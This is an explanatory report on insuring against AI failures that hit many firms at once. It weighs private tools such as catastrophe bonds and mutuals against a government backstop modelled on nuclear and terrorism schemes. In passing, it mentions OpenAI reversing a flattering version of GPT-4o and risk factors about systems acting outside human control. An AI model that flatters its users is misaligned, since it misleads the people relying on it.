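Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage and costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, mostly through lost confidence, stalled investment and the withdrawal of insurance. But the estimate relies on scenarios for cyberattacks, and insurers would owe only part of the direct damage. Insurers need better scenarios, and the report urges risk-modelling firms, the Bank of England and others to start developing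 them. Each scenario would define the event and estimate the probable maximum loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's and a Cambridge research centre have done for cyber catastrophes.

### Why capital may stay away

Suppose the $20 billion failure has a 1% chance of happening each year. Expected claims are $200 million a year, or $4,000 for each of the 50,000 firms. To be sure of paying, insurers would need to hold about $20 billion in capital. If investors want a 10% annual return, that capital costs $2 billion a year, or $40,000 per firm. Each firm would pay $44,000 a year, before expenses, for cover that pays out an average of $4,000 a year.

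The sublimit divides all these amounts by eight. A firm would pay $5,500 for cover worth $500, so the policy would be cheaper but no better value.

The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell made this kind of argument about catastrophe insurance in 1997. Capital may be plentiful, but holding it ready for a rare event is expensive. After 30 years without a disaster, an insurer's shareholders would also want the idle money back, and its customers would wonder what they had been paying for.

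A reinsurer that held the same $20 billion against ten unrelated disasters of this kind could charge each firm about $4,000 for capital instead of $40,000. The premium would then be about $8,000, twice the expected loss, which many firms might accept. Large reinsurers with varied business are therefore best suited to carry this risk. A company that insures only AI may understand the technology better, but it has no unrelated risks to spread its capital across.

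That lower price assumes that an AI failure is unrelated to the reinsurer's other losses. Trout and colleagues report that since ChatGPT's launch, the top AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A failure bad enough to shake confidence in AI could reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived. Investors in pandemic cover faced a similar problem and wanted an extra return for it. A fault that cost $20 billion but left the industry's prospects intact might barely affect share prices, so the extra return should depend on the size of the failure.

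Insurers can also get stuck because sharing catastrophes only helps if enough of them take part. Imagine four insurers that each face a separate $2 billion catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance, and that each can survive a loss of up to $500 million:

| Insurers sharing equally | Each owes per catastrophe | Yearly chance that each fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $1 billion | about 2% |
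| 3 | $667 million | about 3% |
| 4 | $500 million | about 0.06% |

If two or three insurers share their losses, a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. If four share, they can survive one catastrophe and fail only if two happen in the same year. Sharing among four is far safer than staying alone, but no pair gains by starting, so all four have to commit together and trust each other not to leave. The insurers also have to face separate catastrophes. If all their customers use the same model, its failure hits all four insurers at once.

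Insurers are also discouraged from entering the market because one that paid to find out which businesses depend on which AI models would bear the whole cost, while its competitors and their customers would share the benefit. Trout and colleagues call this kind of risk modelling a public good and want insurers to fund it jointly.

### What the private tools would change

Besides sublimits, private companies have four main ways to move or share the loss:

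| Tool | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Provider indemnity | The provider pays some of its customers' claims | One company bears the correlated loss |
| Group captive or mutual | Members share small losses and safety rules | Members may depend on the same model |
| Reinsurance pool | No single insurer bears too much | The total loss stays the same |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors outside insurance supply capital | Nobody has a reliable trigger |

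Several AI providers already indemnify customers against certain claims, mainly over intellectual property. Leung and colleagues doubt that providers will accept open-ended liability for everything customers do with a model. Even under the existing narrow indemnities, many customers might call on the same provider at once if a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright.

Leung and colleagues also list using a second provider as a separate structure, because it makes customers' losses less correlated. An insurer could require a customer to test that it can switch work between the two providers. This would help more with outages than with wrong answers.

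**Captives and mutuals.** A group captive is an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Leung and colleagues find group captives plausible in sectors where firms use AI in similar ways, because members could bear ordinary losses themselves and buy reinsurance for large ones. But these firms are also likely to use the same model for the same task. If 200 hospitals formed a captive and all used one model to summarise patient records, a fault in the model could bankrupt the captive. Reinsurance would prevent this, but the hospitals would need to find a reinsurer willing to cover a shared failure.

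Trout and colleagues propose a mutual through which rival AI developers would insure one another against catastrophe. They model it on the nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and pool incident data, backed by a mutual that gave safer operators discounts. Serious incidents declined sharply, and nuclear insurers have since kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

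A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have an advantage over a captive insurer owned by AI users, because each developer builds its own models and a fault in one member's models need not affect the others. Members could also demand safety improvements that an outside insurer would not know to ask for. But three companies dominate the market for models, so the mutual would have few large members to share a loss. Members would also have to let competitors inspect their work.

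**Reinsurance pools.** Insurers could agree in advance to share the cost of any large provider failure. If 40 insurers split the $20 billion equally, each would owe $500 million, which might give all of them a bad year but keep several from going bankrupt. The pool would need to decide which claims came from the same incident, and to stop insurers from passing it only their riskiest customers. Leung and colleagues see a precedent in terrorism pools, but find it hard to define who would belong in a pool for AI, since nearly every business may soon qualify.

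A catastrophe bond needs a trigger that investors can check, and Leung and colleagues say that no accepted one exists for AI. They consider outages, withdrawn updates, suspended models and total claims as possible triggers. Some of these could match insured losses badly. A bond triggered by a withdrawn update could have paid out when OpenAI reversed its flattering version of GPT-4o, and one triggered by a suspension could have paid out during the 19 days without Claude Fable 5, though neither event produced a documented mass insured loss. But a model that gave bad tax advice for a week could cause billions in losses without an outage or a suspension.

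A trigger based on total claims would follow the losses more closely. However, clients might sue over several years, and investors would have to leave their money in the bond until the total was clear. Investors also have to put up the full amount of cover in advance, whereas a reinsurer can hold the same capital against several unrelated disasters. According to Trout and colleagues, bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The same share of a $20 billion failure would be $100 million.

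Some researchers hope that the price of such a bond would at least show how dangerous investors think advanced AI is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because AI developers know much more about the risk than investors do. Somebody would still have to assess the risk before anyone could sell the bond.

Leung and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear in roughly this order, with indemnities and second providers first and bonds last. They say the correlation created by shared models would matter less than they believe if a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without much disrupting the insurance market.

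### AI developers' own insurance

AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance for themselves. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than any one insurer, or perhaps all insurers together, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

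A prospectus is weak evidence of what insurers can afford. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later say they weren't warned. The warning appears alongside risks such as weaponised AI and systems that act outside human control, which could cost far more than $20 billion. Even if the warning is right, private insurers might still be able to pay for a week of bad tax advice.

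Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Semafor likewise reported that some of the settlement money would come from Anthropic's own funds. The prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

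*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to about $300 million for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The article's sources agreed that the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the company faced. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for model providers. He was most worried that a provider's mistake would become "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

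Even the higher figure is 1.5% of the $20 billion in the scenario. A developer's insurance would also cover little of most customers' losses, because it pays only what the developer legally owes. If a contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, a larger policy would not increase what the customer receives.

A developer could instead pay from its own money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a $20 billion bill would take about 15% of it. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, an expected cost of $200 million a year would be about 0.6% of revenue. A company with this much cash could promise customers compensation at a lower cost than an insurer that had to raise new capital.

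But the promise would be least reliable when customers needed it. A failure large enough to cost them $20 billion might also drive many of them away, so Anthropic would lose revenue just when it had to compensate them. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so less of its cash is available than it appears. To make the promise dependable, a developer would have to set money aside for customers' losses, and it would then face the same holding costs as an insurer.

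### Could insurers offer billions by 2030?

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that by 2030 a large company could buy billions of dollars of affirmative AI cover, stacked in layers from several insurers. The highest reported limit today is $50 million, so it would have to grow twentyfold to reach even $1 billion. AIUC, which led the report, would benefit from that growth. The report's many contributors include staff of insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Aon, among them Kalinich, but contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

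The forecast depends on insurers doing several things together:

- **Data.** They would pool records of AI incidents, including near misses, in a common format.
- **Testing.** They would test customers' AI systems repeatedly instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.
- **Pricing.** They would charge according to how much a customer uses AI, with usage data from the model providers.
- **Standards.** They would require customers to keep logs and meet agreed safety rules.
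- **Accumulation.** They would track which providers their customers depend on and model the losses from a shared failure.

The report admits that competition works against most of this. Insurers with good data have a reason to keep it to themselves, and cyber insurers formed their main data-sharing partnership only in 2021. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, as the cheapest of its four proposals. Trout and colleagues hope to move much faster because AI changes so quickly that old data soon loses its value, which gives insurers less reason to hoard it. Any shared database would also go out of date sooner.

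In the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling and studying closed malpractice claims to find out what was killing patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the project's supporters credit it with a large part of the improvement. Similar work could make ordinary AI mistakes rarer and cheaper to insure. Anaesthetic accidents happen one patient at a time, so reducing them makes insurers' total losses steadier. But safer use of AI at each firm would not stop a provider from sending all the firms the same faulty update.

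The forecast of billions in cover refers to what one company could buy for its own losses, not what insurers could pay after a failure that hit thousands of companies together. The report advises insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet carry, such as losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. A bank could therefore have $2 billion of cover for its AI agent's mistakes, but none for mistakes caused by a fault in the underlying model.

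Such an exclusion would also be difficult to enforce. An investigator trying to show that a wrong answer came from the model, not the customer's own software, might have to run the same request on the bare model, check the data the customer used to adapt it, and review the instructions and documents the system supplied. Trout and colleagues say that few claims would be large enough to justify this work. In a shared failure with 10,000 moderate claims, insurers might spend heavily on investigations or pay many losses they had meant to exclude. They could avoid much of this cost if the provider published a reliable account of the fault, including the dates and kinds of request it affected.

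## 2024–2026: The case for and against a public backstop for AI losses

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying models. Firms that use the models would then bear those losses unless someone else agreed to pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover AI catastrophes and charge developers a fee. The July 2026 report that Trout led and CSIS's September 2026 report favor a layered scheme, in which the government pays only after private companies have paid a great deal. Congress has adopted none of these ideas.

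Some backers have a commercial or institutional interest. AIUC, which led the July report, could sell more cover with a backstop above it. Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the CSIS report and developed the kind of auditing body the report recommends.

### Why a government might promise to pay

The case for a backstop is that a government can carry losses that private insurers cannot, that it will face pressure to pay after a disaster anyway, and that it can charge for coverage and set conditions if it commits beforehand.

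Trout and colleagues write that only the state can insure some risks. A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over many years, so it does not need to keep capital idle in the meantime. That saving could be large. In the earlier example, a $20 billion failure had a 1% chance of happening each year, and most of what each of the 50,000 insured firms paid was the cost of capital. Suppose the government took all losses above $5 billion and charged firms its expected cost:

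| Yearly cost per firm | Insurers carry the whole loss | Government carries losses above $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' expected claims | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Insurers' capital | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Government's expected claims | none | $3,000 |
| Total, before expenses | $44,000 | $14,000 |

Part of the saving comes from taxpayers, who carry $15 billion of risk without the return that investors would demand. Divided among roughly 130 million American households, that is about $115 each, which most people would hardly notice. The burden would be heavier if the failure also caused a recession and reduced tax revenue.

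The example also shows that a backstop can serve two purposes. Private insurers could probably absorb a $20 billion failure, so a government that started paying once losses reached $5 billion would only make cover cheaper. A government that started paying at $50 billion would supply capacity that the private market probably lacks, which is easier to justify.

CSIS makes the stronger historical claim that private insurers covered nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risks only after governments agreed to absorb the worst losses. This claim fits nuclear power best. Some insurers were offering up to $1 billion of terrorism cover before Congress created a backstop in 2002, and Munich Re sells pandemic cover today even though every American proposal for a pandemic backstop failed. A backstop can enlarge a market, but insurers sometimes start selling without one.

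Trout argues that political pressure prevents governments from credibly refusing to rescue a critical industry or help victims of a major disaster. The COVID-19 relief programmes support this claim, but customers bore most of the losses themselves after two failures of shared software, the CrowdStrike crash and the AWS outage. The pressure probably depends on how many jobs are at risk. A shared AI failure that cost $20 billion might lead to no general relief, in which case a backstop would add a public cost instead of replacing a hidden one. After a much larger failure, uninsured firms would ask for help whether or not a backstop existed.

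Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand better security, more disclosure and premium contributions as conditions of a backstop. In return, it could give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, drawn from classified tests of AI models, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Governments have not demanded much in return for past backstops. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance. The American nuclear scheme did charge fees, and Trout and colleagues report that it has earned the government a modest net revenue. But Trout points out that the fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate. Once a company had designed its plant, running it more carefully did not lower the fee.

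### How the nuclear scheme works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers had declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The Act deals with claims by members of the public for injury and damage. For a large commercial reactor, the money comes from these sources in turn:

1. **The plant's insurance** pays roughly the first $500 million.
2. **The whole nuclear industry** pays about the next $13 billion. Operators contribute after the accident, and each owes a share for its reactors even if they ran perfectly.
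3. **Congress** decides what happens above that total. The Act caps the industry's liability there and commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public.

Trout and colleagues say the government covers the third layer, but under the Act, Congress would still have to approve the money after the accident. Victims of the worst accidents would therefore depend on a political decision, much as closed businesses did in 2020.

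At first, the government agreed to indemnify operators above the limit of their private insurance, in exchange for the fees that Trout criticises. The industry's growing joint layer later replaced that indemnity for large commercial reactors. Trout wants any AI scheme either to shift responsibility to private companies over time in a similar way or to have an expiry date.

The joint layer also gives each operator a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants. That incentive may have improved safety more than the government's fees did, since the industry's own institute and mutual insurer inspected plants and rewarded careful operators.

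The scheme fits a shared AI failure less well. A reactor accident happens at a known place and time, and the law directs claims to a single pool of cover, whoever was at fault. The scheme also pays only what someone legally owes the public. But a faulty AI model may reduce the income of thousands of customers whose contracts limit the provider's liability to a year's fees. If a scheme covered only what the provider owed, the accountancy that filed bad tax returns might recover very little.

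Congress could also change the liability rules. Trout argues for making developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic harm. A developer would then owe compensation even if it had been careful, and victims could not sue anyone else. Those rules suit a disaster that injures bystanders, but they are harder to defend for a bad tax return, because the accountancy chose to use the model and could have checked its work.

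### Nuclear and terrorism terms applied to AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme like Price-Anderson in stages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would first collect reports of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and confidentially, but a new law would probably have to compel reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, state insurance regulators would compile a national map of what the AI exclusions leave uncovered. The states already hold the filings, but each regulator sees only its own, and nobody has combined them. Congress could then decide which losses, if any, need a backstop.

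CSIS takes its layers from a sketch in the July report. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would pay next, and the government would cover losses beyond both. CSIS says the exact figures matter less than using public money only after private money runs out, so that insurers and developers still bear some of the loss when a model fails.

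Congress could instead cover AI failures on the same terms as the terrorism programme, where insurers pay a deductible and 20% of losses above it. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the insurers earned $15 billion in premiums in the covered lines the previous year and that the industry pool can pay $25 billion.

| Who pays | $20 billion insured loss | $100 billion insured loss |
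|---|---|---|
| *Terrorism terms* | | |
| Insurers | $6.4 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Government | $13.6 billion | $77.6 billion |
| *Nuclear-style layers* | | |
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $19.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Government | nothing | $74.5 billion |

The layered scheme keeps taxpayers from paying for the smaller failure, but only if the pool can cover it. The nuclear industry divides $13 billion among about 95 reactors, or about $137 million each. If the three main AI providers funded the pool in proportion to their 2026 shares of API spending, Anthropic would owe about $11.3 billion of the $19.5 billion, OpenAI $6.4 billion and Google $1.8 billion. Anthropic's share would be about 70% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, and if its own model had caused the failure, it would owe that money just as customers were leaving.

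The terrorism terms spread the private share among more companies, but the government would pay about two-thirds of a loss that private insurers could perhaps have carried. Surcharges would later repay the Treasury, and unless Congress limited them to AI cover, they would fall on businesses generally, including some that barely use AI.

Both schemes also depend on private insurance being in place. An insurer that excludes AI has no AI claims for the government to share. The terrorism Act dealt with this by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance. If Congress created an AI backstop without either requirement, firms whose policies exclude AI would be no better protected than before. Congress would also have to include professional liability, which the terrorism programme leaves out.

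### Deciding what counts as an AI event

CSIS says the law should define the kind of model failure that qualifies, the total loss that triggers payment, and the authority that certifies it. It warns that lawsuits about a vague trigger could take up a programme's first decade, citing the dispute over Merck's war exclusion, which arose from a 2017 cyberattack and lasted until 2024.

An outage is fairly easy to define because it has a start and an end, but wrong answers are harder. If a model gives bad tax advice for a week after a faulty update, some of the mistakes will come from the update and others would have happened anyway. A programme limited to outages would avoid this problem but exclude the losses that private cover handles worst.

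With a loss threshold, the Treasury could not be sure for a long time that losses had passed the trigger, because the clients of 10,000 firms might sue over five years. Until then, insurers would have to plan as though they might owe everything, and they would lose much of the saving on capital. The Treasury could certify an event using estimates and correct its payments later. Waiting for certainty was a problem with the World Bank's pandemic cover, because the disease kept spreading while the conditions for payment were being met.

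The terrorism programme bars courts from reviewing certification, which avoids litigation but lets the government decide whether it has to pay. Delay is also a concern, and the House's 2026 bill to renew the programme would tighten the certification deadlines, according to Recamara (2026), in *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*. With AI, the government might even cause the loss itself, as it would have if customers had suffered heavily when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after a federal order. A law creating an AI backstop would need to state whether such losses qualify.

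Certifying the fault before adding up the losses would avoid some of these problems. A technical agency could publish which model version was faulty, on which dates and for which kinds of request, and insurers could match their claims against that description. The agency would need access to the provider's records, which Congress could make a condition of the backstop.

### Charging developers for the risk

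Trout's 2024 proposal has the most detailed answer to the problem of price. It would make participation compulsory for developers that train models above a certain amount of computing power. The government would indemnify them directly and charge a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and would survey independent experts and the developers to estimate how likely each one is.

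Developers know the most about their models but have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people for answers that prove more common than predicted. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The main part of an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share.

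Suppose the survey asks whether a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening within ten years. Respondents predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 35% do. "Yes" then scores log(35/20), or about 0.56, and "no" scores log(65/80), or about −0.21. Respondents do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect "yes" to be more common than other people predict.

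The method works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber developers. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's own fee. Lying would then help a developer only if it colluded with others, and Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

Some of the revenue would pay for safety research, through a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula is meant for research that benefits every developer but that each would rather have the others fund.

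Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing. Honest survey answers can also be wrong, and nobody has experience of the disasters in question. The fee has a further weakness for shared-model failures because it depends on the computing power used in training. A model trained with little computing power but used by 50,000 accountancies could cause a larger insured loss than one trained with much more that has few customers. A fee based on how many firms use a model, and for what, would follow that risk more closely.

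### Would a guarantee weaken care or private insurance?

CSIS argues that its backstop would cost nothing if the risk turns out to be manageable, because it would never pay. But a guarantee changes behaviour even before it pays. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured parties less careful, even though it has never paid a claim. A free guarantee also has a value every year. In the $20 billion example, it would be worth at least its expected cost of $150 million a year.

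A public backstop could make several parties less careful about AI. Customers might stop paying for a second provider, and insurers would have less reason to charge more when most of their customers use the same model. Cheap insurance would also make developers' products easier to sell, and developers might come to depend on a guarantee they don't pay for. The market could then become more concentrated, and the worst possible failure could become larger.

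Supporters can reply that insurers and developers would still bear the first losses, and that Congress could charge more for cover concentrated on one provider. The first reply is stronger under the layered scheme, where private companies would pay the first $25.5 billion in the example above. Charging more for concentration would depend on knowing which models policyholders use, and insurers mostly lack that information.

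Congress could also attach audits to the guarantee. CSIS favours licensed auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require companies that develop cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire such an auditor within a year and again every six months. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as issuers of securities chose their rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that a public body would license the auditors, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These measures would remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor would still want the developer to hire it again.

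In May 2026, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about the insurability of AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", as CSIS quotes them. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. If they are right, a backstop introduced now might discourage insurers and investors from developing private cover, which could not compete with a free or cheap public guarantee.

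Their comparison with cyber insurance supports their case on ordinary losses, but it gives weaker support on shared failures, because cyber insurers have so far paid only a small part of the losses from those. CSIS overstates the opposite case when it says that cyber losses stay within individual organisations' systems while AI losses have no such limit. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update both spread through software that many companies shared, and the cyber market survived them without a federal guarantee.

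It is also hard to set the threshold for a government backstop before any large loss has occurred. If Congress set it too low, the government would subsidise losses that insurers could carry, while too high a threshold would do little to bring cover back. CSIS accepts this objection, so it puts data collection first. But a large failure might come before the data does, and Congress would then have to design a scheme in a hurry.

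Another objection is that insurers may not make their customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the record of cyber insurance and concluded that regulators should require standard reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to generate the data. CSIS counts them among the sharpest critics of the idea that insurers can regulate AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes similar criticisms in the wider literature, including that insurers have underpriced risks to win business and that some have encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders hide information.

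Trout thinks insurance can reduce harm in the right conditions, especially harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid harming their customers, who can go elsewhere. By that reasoning, insurance would do less to prevent a faulty update that costs a provider's customers money than to prevent a disaster that injures bystanders. A government that wanted safer updates in return for a backstop should therefore set the requirements itself and not assume that insurers will.

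### Compulsory mutuals and yearly scenario exercises

Congress could require private cover without promising public money. Trout, who had joined AIUC by 2025, proposes a narrow mandate for the few companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies would have to insure against catastrophic risks but not routine ones, ideally through a single mutual that they owned together. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them, because nobody outside that company would examine the risk.

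A single specialist mutual insurer would not have to cut prices or lower its standards to compete for business. It could also pay for safety research that helps all its members, which a competing insurer has little reason to do. Trout does not expect developers to form such a mutual without a mandate. Even with a mandate, the members would have to raise the money among themselves. The mutual would also cover only what developers owe, so a small firm that lost income would benefit only if the law gave it a claim against the developer.

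Regulators could also make insurers estimate how much a shared failure would cost them. Trout and colleagues recommend that Lloyd's, the Bank of England's insurance regulator and the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office commission or encourage AI disaster scenarios. The Treasury office could do this as part of the terrorism programme. In a yearly exercise, the regulator would describe one event, such as a week of wrong answers from a widely used model, and every insurer would report how much it would owe and how much it expected to recover from reinsurers.

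The answers could expose mistakes that no single company would notice. Suppose insurers reported that they would recover $12 billion from reinsurance, while the reinsurers expected to pay only $8 billion. At least one side would have misread its contracts, as several companies did during the pandemic. The two sides could then fix the wording before a real loss. The exercise would also push insurers to ask which models their customers use. It would add no capital, but it would cost much less than a guarantee and would produce the information needed to design one.

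### Congress and foreign governments in 2026

In 2026, Congress moved to renew the existing federal backstop for terrorism losses. The House passed an extension to 2034 by a large majority in June (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills add seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

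The House then scheduled a vote on the Senate's version for December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). The House used a procedure for widely supported bills that requires a two-thirds majority. If the House approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president.

An extension would not make the programme a backstop for AI accidents. The Treasury Secretary can certify only acts meant to coerce the American public or government, and a provider that ships a faulty update has no such aim. A terrorist attack that exploited a flaw in a shared model might qualify, because the programme can already apply to cyberattacks certified as terrorism. Even then, policy exclusions could leave firms exposed. Snape (2026) describes this gap in existing cyberterrorism cover in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism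 backstop*.

The renewal had organised support. An insurers' trade association told Hemenway that construction projects across the country need terrorism cover to get financing. Lenders do not generally require insurance against the failure of an AI model, so no comparable group of borrowers is pushing for an AI backstop. That could change if contractors start losing bids because of AI exclusions. CSIS says the federal government has so far taken no position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract.

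The British and European measures that CSIS describes are not AI backstops either. Britain's terrorism pool, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, but a faulty model usually involves neither physical damage nor terrorism. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, wants to rebuild the liability rules and create a public register of AI incidents for insurers to use. Bruegel's proposals would help victims bring claims and insurers set prices, but would not supply money for a loss too large for the market.

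China has gone further in using public policy to expand cover. Its March 2026 guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance for AI and other priority technologies, with pilots in three regions. The aim is to help companies adopt new technology faster. Technology insurance premiums reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the Chinese insurance industry overall. CSIS doesn't give the size of the reserves, so it is unclear whether they could pay for a failure that hit thousands of policyholders at once.
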